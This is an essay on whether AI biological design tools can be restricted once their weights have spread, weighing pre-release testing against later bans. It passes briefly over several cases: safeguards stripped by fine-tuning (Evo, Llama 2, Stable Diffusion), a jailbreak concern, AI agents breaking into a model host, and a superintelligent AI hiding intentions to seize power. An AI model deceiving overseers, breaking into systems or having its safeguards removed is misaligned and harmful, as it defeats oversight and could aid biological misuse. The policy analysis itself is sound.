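# Can AI tools for biological design be restricted after they have spread?

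## What biological design tools are and how far they have spread

Biological design tools are AI models that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts. Developers train them on biological data, such as protein structures and DNA sequences, whereas chatbots are trained mostly on text. Biologists use the tools to look for drugs, engineer enzymes and design vaccines. The tools are also dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. For example, a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape the immune system is useful to a vaccine developer, but it could also be useful to someone who wants such a virus.

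University groups build most of these tools, and many are free to download. A government that wants to limit misuse can influence who gets a tool if it acts before the release. Any rule it imposes afterwards is a late restriction, meaning that it applies to a tool many people already have on their own computers. How much such a rule can still achieve depends a good deal on what has spread and who controls it.

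### Raising the ceiling and widening access

The term "biological design tool" comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a taxonomy of risks by Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford. He wanted to distinguish these tools from large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because he thought the two contribute to misuse in different ways.

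Sandbrink argues that LLMs mostly help more people do what experts can already do. They can explain published science to a beginner, combine knowledge from several fields and help when an experiment goes wrong. He thinks design tools mostly increase the maximum possible harm, because they may let skilled people make something that nobody could make before. His worst case is a pathogen much more dangerous than anything in nature.

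His example of the access problem is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed. The cult's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, but one hypothesis is that he misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working with. A tutor might have corrected that misunderstanding. A protein design model would probably have helped him little, because inventing new proteins was not his difficulty.

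Sandbrink thought this division might not last. Design tools would lower barriers too if they came to produce designs that work without laboratory testing. LLMs fine-tuned (trained further) on biological data could themselves become the most powerful design tools. The combination of LLMs and design tools worried him more than either alone, because it would put the higher ceiling within reach of more people. He also described the risks as largely speculative at the time.

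The boundary has since become less clear. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to put their biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools for them. Not every AI tool in biology belongs in a discussion of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that contribute materially to design, engineering or experimental planning, and mostly leaves aside those that only classify or check data. The surveys of the field cover a wider range of tools, which affects what their percentages mean.

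### What goes in and what comes out

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things use about twenty kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts the shape from the string of letters. With a design model, the user specifies a job, such as binding to a particular site on another protein, and the model returns a shape or a string of letters for a protein that should do it.

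Genome models do similar work on DNA, which has four letters. Given a stretch of DNA, a genome model can estimate how much changing one letter is likely to matter, or continue the stretch with new sequence that resembles its training data.

Suppose a laboratory wants to block a receptor that helps a tumour grow. The researchers give a design model the receptor's structure and mark the site they want to cover. The model returns candidate sequences for small proteins, known as binders, that should stick to that site. The researchers then make some of the candidates and test which ones bind. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a project that used RFdiffusion, an openly available protein design model, to make binders that hold their targets about as tightly as therapeutic antibodies do.

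The models still struggle with cases that differ a lot from their training data, and Teran highlights new evaluations showing that they predict the effects of viral mutations poorly. Large general-purpose models are not always the best. In a November 2025 benchmark, specialised models predicted gene activity better than general DNA models did. The experts Teran interviewed saw steady refinement up to April 2026, with no fundamental shift.

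These models output computer files, which cannot infect anyone by themselves. To turn a file into a physical organism, someone has to choose among the candidates, obtain the DNA (usually from a company that makes it to order), get it to function in a laboratory and test whether the result behaves as predicted, often more than once. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the move from planning to physical work as a distinct point on the pathway to harm. Sandbrink thought that checks on synthetic DNA at this point would be among the most effective measures against misuse of either kind of model. Harvard's Belfer Center lists the need for laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental validation among the remaining barriers, but judges that these physical barriers are weakening.

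### Four things that can spread

A developer can separately release hosted access to a biological design tool, its code, its weights, or the data and know-how that others would need to rebuild the model. Who can still shut off use of the tool depends on which of these the developer has released.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers. Users send requests through a web page or a programming interface (an API) and receive the results. The host can refuse a customer, block a type of request, keep records or close the service. It loses control only of results it has already delivered. A growing number of companies sell biological design this way, according to one of Teran's interviewees. A developer can also limit access to selected researchers, as Google DeepMind does with its protein design system AlphaProteo, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

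Code is the set of instructions for running a model (inference code) or for training one (training code). The owner of a public repository can take it down, which stops new downloads from that address but doesn't affect existing copies. But code alone may not help much, because a person who has the inference code without the weights must train the model before it gives useful answers.

Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machine without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer can withdraw the official download or stop issuing new versions, and a hosting platform can delete its copy, but neither can disable the copies people have already downloaded. Sandbrink adds that once the weights are public, users can remove any safeguards the developer built in. Zakaria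 (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a slide presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, states that nobody can recall or effectively restrict a tool after open release. The claim about recall is hard to dispute for weights. It is much less obvious that nobody can effectively restrict a tool, because a restriction could also act on new downloads, later versions or the laboratory steps.

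Other people can rebuild a model if they have the data and know-how, and control over these is spread among many parties. Database operators can limit future downloads but cannot retrieve past ones, and no one can withdraw a published method from the scientists who have read it. Rebuilding takes work, so models spread more slowly this way than by copying files. The amount of work depends on the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that training runs for biological models range from about 10^17 to 10^24 arithmetic operations where developers report them. The smallest runs take roughly a day on a single graphics processor. The largest cost millions of dollars, but use only about a hundredth of the computation behind the largest general AI systems.

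Epoch believes that the quality and supply of data hold biological models back more than computing power does. This complicates rules that require developers to report very large training runs. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that such rules assume computation predicts capability. That is a fair assumption for chatbots but an open question for biological tools, so a reporting threshold could miss a risky model because it took little computing power to train.

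Much of the training data is public. Among the 1,009 models for which Epoch could identify training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures, and 93 used UniProt, a collection of protein sequences. Developers also build on each other's models. In Epoch's database, 253 models are fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and 58 of those start from ESM-2, a family of protein models. So people can use a model with open weights as it is or build other tools from it, some of which the original developer may never hear about.

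Teran reports that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, two companies that design drugs with AI, give outsiders no access to their latest models, and that gains in performance increasingly come from private datasets. But the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, which is about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software in December 2025, and the OpenFold consortium published all of its training data. If companies end up holding the best data, the newest capabilities may become harder to rebuild from public materials, but the tools already in circulation would be unaffected.

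### Counting the open tools

Two projects have tried to measure how open the field is, and at first sight their results are hard to reconcile.

Epoch published the larger count in April 2026, with funding from Sentinel Bio. Its staff searched academic databases for papers about AI models in biology released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidates. They used language models to filter the papers and extract details about the models. The final database has 1,196 models, including frontier LLMs and research agents as well as biological design tools. Researchers reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand. For the rest, they checked every claim about safeguards but otherwise relied on the AI-extracted entries.

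RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. They collected tools in eight categories and scored 57 state-of-the-art ones for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated Red, the highest level of concern, 15 were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria's slides put the initial pool at 1,131 tools, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that cites evidently the same exercise, puts it at 1,107. In both accounts, the tools come from 76 countries. The discrepancy does not affect the percentages below, which all concern the 57 scored tools.

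| Project | Models or tools counted | What counts as open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 1,196 models | Code to run the model | 58% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 1,196 models | Training data | 46% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 1,196 models | Code to train the model | 28% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 1,196 models | Weights | 23% |
| Global Risk Index, September 2025 | 57 state-of-the-art tools | At least one open-source component | 82.5% (47 tools) |
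| Global Risk Index, September 2025 | 13 tools rated Red | Fully open source | 61.5% (8 tools) |

(The tool counts in the last two rows are arithmetic from the percentages.)

Epoch's 23% and the index's 82.5% differ mostly because they measure different kinds of openness. A tool with public code and private weights is open by the index's looser measure but is not counted in Epoch's 23%. Epoch's categories also overlap, since one model can have open weights, open code and open data, so their shares cannot be meaningfully added together. The two sources come closest to agreeing that few developers keep tight control of their tools. Epoch found that only 3.8% of models were available solely through an API.

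Epoch's rule for evidence lowers its figures. Epoch told the language model to support every claim of openness with an explicit quotation from the paper, and to leave the field blank if the paper did not mention availability. The count would therefore miss weights that a research group put online a month after publication, or put in the repository without mentioning it in the text. It seems safer to read 23% as a rough minimum for the models in the database than as a best estimate. That minimum is still about 275 sets of downloadable weights from roughly a year and a half of releases.

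Epoch's database may also make the field look more open than it is. It omits in-house models that companies have not published papers about, and Epoch acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms build for themselves. Epoch also left out papers that it would have had to buy individually.

Epoch counted only recent releases, so its count leaves out older tools that people may still have on their computers. Sandbrink, who described biological design tools as frequently open-source, gave RFdiffusion, ProGen2 and Ankh as examples in 2023. All three came out before the period Epoch covered. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) noticed a similar gap when they worked with Epoch's data for *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short hackathon project. The data did not include ProteinMPNN, an influential protein design tool.

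The 61.5% figure needs more caution than it usually gets, because it represents eight tools out of thirteen, and a different verdict on one tool would move it by nearly eight percentage points. More importantly, the index scored tools on maturity and availability as well as capability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes the Red group's misuse potential as a matter of "dangerous capabilities and accessibility". If being easy to obtain helps put a tool in the Red group, the presence of many open tools there is partly a result of the scoring. The figure does not show that dangerous capabilities are more likely to be open than harmless ones. Outsiders also cannot easily check the ratings, because the index does not name the tools it assessed, presumably to avoid directing people to dangerous ones.

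Despite these caveats, by the index's own ratings at least eight of the Red tools, those that most worried its assessors, were fully open by September 2025. That count is more informative than any percentage for someone considering a late restriction, because it means that some of the tools they would like to restrict can no longer be recalled. Five Red tools were not fully open, so their developers or hosts may still have something to withhold.

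*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Development is also spread across many countries, though less evenly than the figure of 76 suggests. Zakaria traces the 57 state-of-the-art tools to 24 countries, and in Epoch's data the United States and China together account for most models. A restriction in one country would miss many developers, but one adopted by both the United States and China would cover more of the field than the number of countries implies.

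Safeguards are rare by every count. Villalobos and Atanasov, who described an earlier version of Epoch's database in 2025, found them in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and noted that the most capable models tended to have more of them. Their finding is apparently the source of the figure of 3% of 375 tools in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

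The 2026 database gives almost the same share of models with safeguards, 3.2%, but more than half of those models are frontier LLMs, nearly all of which have safeguards. Among the other models the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models, judging by Epoch's percentages. Roughly six of those, including the genome model Evo 2, rely on leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data. Epoch did not test whether any of the safeguards work, and it warns that some are easy to remove.

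## The case for restricting tools before release

Nobody can recall published weights, and some researchers consider this the main reason to restrict dangerous tools before release. Jeff Kaufman, who worked at the biosecurity group SecureBio, made this argument about language models in *Public Weights?* (2023). He discussed an experiment in which his colleagues had cheaply retrained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer questions about obtaining a pandemic virus.

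In the comments under *Public Weights?*, one reader argued that current models only saved experts some time. The reader doubted that developers would keep their weights private now, but thought they might agree to once the technology was dangerous. Kaufman answered that with published weights there is "no going back". A developer who learns that a private model can help people cause a pandemic can restrict access or modify the model. Neither would fix the copies of a model that is already public, so waiting for a first incident means learning about the problem too late. Kaufman hoped developers would keep even the next round of models private, or at least test them thoroughly before publishing them.

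Kaufman disliked this conclusion because he thought limiting LLM access to a few cautious, heavily regulated organisations would waste much of the technology's promise. But he saw no alternative unless someone invented safeguards that users could not easily remove. His argument also applies to biological design tools, because it depends on how weights spread and hardly at all on what the model does.

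### Release as the loss of an option

A developer who withholds a tool this year can still release it next year, but one who publishes the weights cannot take them back. Withholding is therefore worth something extra if important evidence may arrive in the meantime. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper about tasks that resist automation, recounts that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalised this idea in environmental economics in 1974. They called the extra worth "quasi-option value". Anyone who compares only the expected benefits and harms of releasing today, as if there were no later decision to make, leaves it out.

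However, people can also get evidence by using a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and that it can never scale back down. People learn about the technology partly by using it and partly by waiting. Using it risks locking in harm, while waiting delays the gains. The firm's incentives are also skewed, because it may not bear all the harm it causes or may collect an outsized share of the gains.

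Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A hosted design tool suits such a policy because the host can admit users gradually and stop if something looks wrong, whereas publishing the weights can take a tool from a handful of users to anyone who wants it in a single release. Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that a regulator may lose the incentive to carry out its policy as the technology grows, which is a reason to discount promises to restrict a tool later if it proves dangerous.

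### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a tool brings 10 units of benefit a year for five years, and would cause 1,000 units of harm if it were dangerous. The developer can release it at once or spend a year testing it. The test catches 80% of dangerous tools but also wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. The developer never releases a tool that fails.

If a tool has a 5% chance of being dangerous, releasing it immediately brings 50 units of benefit and 50 units of expected harm (5% of 1,000), for a net of 0. Testing delays release by a year, so a tool that passes brings only 40 units of benefit. There is an 85.5% chance that the tool is safe and passes and a 1% chance that it is dangerous and passes, so the total chance of passing is 86.5%. Testing first therefore brings 34.6 units of expected benefit and 10 of expected harm, for a net of 24.6.

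At a 0.5% chance of danger, immediate release becomes better than testing first. Its expected harm falls to 5 units, less than the loss from testing's delays and wrongly blocked tools.

| Chance that the tool is dangerous | Net value of immediate release | Net value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 24.6 |
| 1.8% (break-even) | about 32 | about 32 |
| 0.5% | 45 | 34.9 |

Release is equally irreversible in all three rows, so irreversibility alone is not enough to decide whether to wait. In the bottom row, even a test that caught every dangerous tool would not be worth the delay if it blocked 10% of the safe ones.

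The break-even point also depends on how much harm restrictions could prevent after release. The example assumes they would prevent none. If they could prevent half of the harm, the break-even chance of danger would rise from 1.8% to about 3.8%, so testing before release would make sense for fewer tools.

The example also assumes that nobody benefits from a withheld tool. Suppose approved scientists could get half the usual benefit from it, both during the test year and after a failed test, without adding any risk. The break-even chance would then fall to about 0.9%. This is much of the appeal of tiered access for verified users, which NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes.

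The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends something close to the option argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, where he argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should accept a burden now to keep the option of preventing it later. But he adds that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides. If a drug arrives a year late because its design tool was under review, the deaths it would have prevented that year are irreversible too. Sunstein (2010) also points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards.

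Someone can accept that release is permanent and very harmful and still not oppose it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post about language models, roughly estimates that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. The author still thinks release probably does more good than harm, mainly because open weights help outside researchers work on the risk of losing control of AI. That benefit has little to do with protein design, but anyone who wants to withhold a tool still has to show that its expected harm exceeds its benefits, not only that release is permanent.

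### Testing only the riskiest models

If most tools are very unlikely to be dangerous, the sensible policy is to test only the few that are more likely to be. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed roughly this in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024). They want governments to require evaluations before release, but only for a narrow class of advanced biological models. In the United States, a federal agency would have the power to evaluate these models and impose safety measures if necessary.

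A model could fall into the class if its developers trained it with a very large amount of computation, for example more than 10^26 operations, and very large quantities of biological data. It could also fall into the class with less computation if they trained it on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data on what makes viruses capable of pandemic spread.

Officials would set the danger thresholds in advance and favor openness by default. If a model crossed a threshold, they could limit access or require the developer to offer it only through an API. Testing directly whether a model can design a dangerous pathogen could itself be dangerous, so evaluators would sometimes use harmless stand-ins. Bloomfield and colleagues expected the models of 2024 to pass the evaluations. They still wanted rules because they thought voluntary assessment would not be enough,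 given academics' limited biosecurity expertise and the pressure on them to publish quickly.

On present evidence, the computation criterion would cover few, if any, specialised biological tools. Even the largest training runs for such models reported in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used about a hundredth of the computation in the example threshold. Regulators would therefore have to rely on the data criterion for nearly all specialised tools, and it would miss a dangerous one whose developers used only public data. However, Bloomfield and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example and wanted regulators to be able to revise the definition.

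In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) found no legally binding rules for reducing the misuse risks of biological models. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system of pre-deployment review. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, but Tech Policy Press reports that the official guidelines confine that category to models that generate language or turn text into images or video, which leaves out most biological design tools.

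Few developers assess the risks voluntarily. Epoch AI found documented pre-release risk assessments for 2.5% of the models in its database. Frontier LLMs made up 60% of the models with assessments, which leaves about a dozen others.

### Why rules made for chatbots fit badly

Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, had already described four difficulties that any regulator would face.

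- People disagree about which capabilities to permit. A rule needs a definition of a "biological design tool of concern", and nobody had agreed on one.
- Many tools are too small for limits on computing power to catch. RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, took four weeks to train on eight graphics processors, at a cost of about $10,000. That was at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, less than a two-hundredth of the reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)
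- The developers are scattered across many countries and are often academics. The White House could begin its voluntary commitments for general AI with seven companies. Biology has no such short list, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford good cybersecurity.
- Publishing the weights exposes safeguards to removal. Moulange and colleagues took their example from image generation, where users could very easily disable the safety filter in the open model Stable Diffusion.

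The developers of Evo, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from its training data, then published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that other scientists got around this exclusion within weeks by fine-tuning Evo on data about harmless viruses that infect humans.

Vague definitions, cheap training and scattered developers hinder early rules as well as late ones. But rules are easier to enforce before a model's weights are published, because a regulator then has to reach only one research group rather than everyone with a copy. Scattered developers are also less of a problem for the largest models. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 models that took the most computation to train involved an American author.

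Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures and picked out seven as particularly promising. Two of the seven are incompatible with open weights: hosted access that the developer can revoke, and identity checks on users. But the seven also include DNA synthesis screening and securing laboratory equipment, which a government could introduce after a tool has spread.

### Recognising a dangerous tool in advance

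Testing before release is worth the delay only if evaluators know what to look for, and critics can fairly say that they do not yet know. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) favour such tests in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, but concede that developers and policymakers have not broadly agreed on which features of a model add most to the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model may also score well because the test questions resemble its training data. A developer could use cryptography to prove that a private model had passed a particular test, but not that it has no hazardous capabilities.

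Suppose the evaluators in the worked example are guessing, and their test blocks 10% of tools whether they are dangerous or safe. If a tool has a 5% chance of being dangerous, testing it first then nets −9 units, which is worse than releasing it immediately.

But the test doesn't have to be very good. At the same 5% chance, and with 10% of safe tools still wrongly blocked, testing is better than immediate release once it catches about 29% of the dangerous tools. Evaluators can also start with the categories that Pannu and colleagues take from existing policy on dual-use research. Scientists in that field have spent years working out which experiments deserve special care, such as those that make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Pannu and colleagues would give priority to capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. The categories are still broad, and someone has to turn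 each one into a measurement.

Hanke and colleagues reply more convincingly that reviewers can often recognise a risky tool before it exists. A chatbot's knowledge of weapons is an unintended result of broad training, so its developers have to test for it, but many biological tools have a specific purpose from the start. A team that sets out to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity knows its aim when it applies for funding. Hanke and colleagues therefore want a review of risks and benefits before development begins, whenever developers can reasonably expect a dangerous capability or plan to train on sensitive pathogen data. They expect only a small fraction of models to need this review.

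A review before release can still change a tool's design. Developers can leave hazardous data out of training, or commit in advance to managed access if later tests show a specified capability. The review can also lead to different restrictions for different capabilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that do biological work, recommends mitigating the ability to evade DNA screening for all users, while offering other capabilities, such as operating laboratory robots, through tiered access.

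Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that early review has weaknesses. Experts may disagree about what a developer could "reasonably" have anticipated. In universities, lead scientists would have to flag their own projects, even when they might lose money or time by doing so. Strict but slow reviews could push the work to countries with weaker oversight. Hanke and colleagues would therefore keep the process voluntary at first and require it only once it had proved effective and practical.

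Their reply also works less well for biological foundation models, which have no single purpose that would reveal the danger. Reviewers of these models have to rely more on the training data and on tests of the finished model. General-purpose models, including frontier LLMs, are only about 13% of Epoch's database, but a mistake about one foundation model can spread into the many tools built on it.

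## The case that restrictions can come later

Some people accept that published model weights cannot be withdrawn but still think governments can wait to impose restrictions. There are two independent arguments for this view. The first is that governments resist preparing for a disaster but act forcefully after a small one, so early campaigning is mostly wasted effort. The second is that few people need specialised biological software, so a government could ban it fairly easily if it proved dangerous.

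### Waiting for a first small disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the political argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He discusses open-weight AI in general, mainly language models, but not biological design tools.

His examples are 9/11, COVID and the "Hugging Face incident" of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a company that hosts open models. In his view, the public resents people who ask for precautions before a disaster or restraint after one, so campaigning early uses up a lot of goodwill. He would do it only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

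A superintelligent AI that wanted to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so Alexander thinks people should campaign about that risk now. By contrast, criminals who hack with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects the government to step in long before the internet collapses.

Bioterrorism scares him more than hacking does, but he expects a warning there too. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale to mass killing. And before AI makes attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He predicts that the government will then "go into panic mode and ban everything".

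Alexander also thinks an early campaign would lose. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, signed a letter dated 24 July 2026 supporting open weights. Alexander has some sympathy with the signatories, because open weights let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He would still back good policies that happen to restrict open weights, as long as their supporters admitted this side effect.

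His theory is plausible, but he has hardly tested it. Governments reacted in all three of his examples, and he doesn't look for small disasters that they ignored.

### Whether a warning would come

Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier. Even if they don't, he expects the hacking to get people's attention.

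How much more frequent would they have to become? *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an article on why attacks are so rare, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. That is roughly one in forty years. Suppose fatal attacks happen independently of one another at a steady rate, and that either two or five years pass between mildly helpful AI and very dangerous AI. (Both intervals are invented.) The chance of at least one fatal attack in the interval is then:

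| Frequency of fatal attacks | Two-year interval | Five-year interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the past | 5% | 12% |
| Ten times the past rate | 39% | 71% |
| Fifty times the past rate | 92% | More than 99% |

So Alexander's argument depends on a large increase in attacks while AI is still only slightly helpful. The table also favors his argument because it counts every fatal attack as a small one.

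Failed attacks and arrests are more common than deaths and might also serve as warnings. Alexander mentions a home laboratory in Las Vegas, which police and the FBI raided in January 2026, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI. But President Trump's executive order on AI that June was mild. It lets developers choose whether to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, according to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026). The Las Vegas near miss had no clear link to AI, so it is a poor test of Alexander's prediction, but it suggests that a warning would have to be fairly serious to lead to strong restrictions.

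A deeper problem is that Alexander's example uses anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, so a somewhat larger or more capable attack kills somewhat more people. An attack with a contagious agent might go unnoticed if the agent fails to spread, but if it spreads well, the first attack may be the catastrophe. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* attributes most of its expected deaths to a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed around 30 million people. If most of the danger comes from such a pandemic, we can't count on attacks getting worse gradually.

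### What carries over to design tools

Alexander's point about public reluctance to pay for prevention isn't specific to language models, and it probably holds for biological design tools too. His reasons for expecting a mild first attack apply much less well to these tools.

Alexander's argument relies on most bioterrorists being incompetent. But Moulange and colleagues expect misuse of design tools to come first from capable people with plenty of resources, such as those in state weapons programmes or existing research facilities. They think less skilled users could follow later, as the tools become easier to use and work together better. Alexander expects nearly the reverse, with clumsy attackers coming first and alerting everyone to the skilled ones. A state programme would also try to keep its work secret, so its early successes might not alert anyone.

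Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used a design tool, and running a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer.

The warning might also prompt a ban on the wrong tools. Alexander's anthrax mailer sounds like someone who would use a chatbot, and a government that panicked over such an attack, or over hacking, would probably write its rules for language models. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI already leave out most biological design tools, and an emergency law could easily do the same.

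Alexander also takes some comfort from the fact that people who download a large language model cannot improve on it the way a leading AI company can. But biologists routinely fine-tune open biological models into new tools, and university groups can afford to train some leading models from scratch. By the time an incident happened, a government might have to deal with many related tools as well as the one the attacker used.

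### Whether specialised tools are easier to ban

The argument about the tools themselves comes from a comment thread under *Public Weights?*, Jeff Kaufman's 2023 post on language models. One commenter, Aidan O'Gara, thought that open language models added little to the risk, because most of the difficulty lay in making and releasing a pathogen. He worried more about tools that could design pathogens worse than existing ones. He knew of no such tool, but he thought that if one emerged, governments could restrict that kind of model specifically. This would have far smaller downsides than banning all open language models.

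Kaufman replied that he would welcome restrictions on design tools but was more pessimistic about them than about restrictions on general language models. O'Gara asked why, arguing that a ban on a specialised technology ought to be easier because far more people find language models useful. He added that President Biden's executive order on AI, then still in force, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data, which suggested that officials already considered these models especially risky.

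O'Gara then tried to guess Kaufman's reasons. One guess was that biologists who already used the tools would naturally oppose a ban, though he added that open language models probably had even more users who would object. His other guess was that biology policy might be better established and therefore harder to change. The later replies turned to the dangers of known viruses, and Kaufman did not defend the point about biologists, so it remains O'Gara's guess.

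Biologists are organised enough to take part in any fight over a ban on design tools. In December 2024, people associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of scientists who develop and use protein design software, answered a government consultation on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Rosetta Commons' *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2024) drew on written feedback from researchers across the field. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium has also published a white paper, Rivera's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), which begins with access controls. Biologists may also care more about losing a tool than the average chatbot user does, since the loss could end a research project.

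Still, O'Gara's view of the comparison seems more convincing. A consortium of protein designers is a much weaker opponent than 235 companies that include Nvidia and Amazon. The opposition would also depend on how much the government tried to ban. A ban on structure predictors would affect laboratories all over biology, but a rule for models that predict how viruses escape immunity would affect far fewer people, and some of them might support it.

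But this is not much of a reason to wait. If design tools are easier to ban than chatbots, they are easier to ban now, too. Alexander wants to avoid an early fight because the other side is so strong, but O'Gara's argument implies that it is weaker for design tools, so anyone who accepts that argument has less reason to follow Alexander's advice on them. Waiting also gives more biologists time to build their work around the tools.

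### Acting on evidence instead of deaths

A late restriction could come before any attack. Later in the same thread, O'Gara suggested that research could build political support for one. If scientists showed that known pathogens would kill more than 100 million people if released, he expected the White House to restrict open language models significantly within a year or two. Kaufman was wary of this kind of research because publicising a high estimate would make an attack more likely. A government could review the evidence in private, but that would make it less useful for persuading the public.

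Another possibility is to write a rule now that applies only once models reach a certain capability. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that open models should ideally lag a year or two behind the best closed ones, so that people have time to prepare. If open models seemed likely to catch up, the author would require developers to delay publishing the weights. Defenders could use the model during the delay, perhaps through an API.

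This avoids Alexander's reliance on casualties, but the trigger does not work well for biology. University groups publish many leading design tools as soon as they are ready, so there is often no closed tool for the open ones to catch up with. Regulators would instead have to agree on how to define the dangerous capability.

### Restricting only the successors

People who want to wait can also argue that a government need not retrieve existing copies of a tool if it will be obsolete within a few years. The government would only have to control the next versions, and users would gradually abandon the old one.

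There is some reason to think this could work for language models. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blog post, argues that open releases are not inevitable. Large models are extremely expensive to train, and the author is almost certain that open releases don't pay for themselves. Companies publish them because of overinvestment in AI, prestige, lax regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. The author doubts that a Chinese laboratory would keep publishing its weights if it took the lead. A government might therefore stop the supply of new open models by influencing a few companies, or the companies might stop on their own.

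A rule for successors to biological tools would have to reach many more groups, except perhaps for the largest models. These groups are often academics who expect to publish their work.

A design tool can be obsolete for scientists but still useful to an attacker. Scientists switch when a better tool appears because they want the best results, but the old tool can still do everything it did before. An attacker who only needs it to be good enough has no reason to stop using it, although defences may improve in the meantime. How quickly released capabilities lose their value is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from tool to tool.

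Combining this reply with Alexander's argument creates a further difficulty. If someone carries out the first small attack with an open design tool, and the government responds by restricting new releases, the rule won't cover the one tool known to have helped an attacker. That is tolerable only if the tools released by then can help cause a small disaster but not a large one.

### Political, legal and practical feasibility

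Someone who says that restrictions "can come later" might mean that a government would be willing to adopt them, that it would have the legal means to impose them, or that they would reduce misuse. Alexander's argument supports only the first. He is advising campaigners on how to spend their political capital, and he does not explain how a ban would deal with models that people had already downloaded.

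The legal means of restricting a tool depend heavily on who controls it. According to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, the US government used its export-control powers to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, after concerns about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). This counts somewhat against Alexander's view of politics, since officials were responding to a concern rather than to deaths. But they were dealing with one company that hosted its own models. If a model's weights have been published, officials have no single host to give such an order to.

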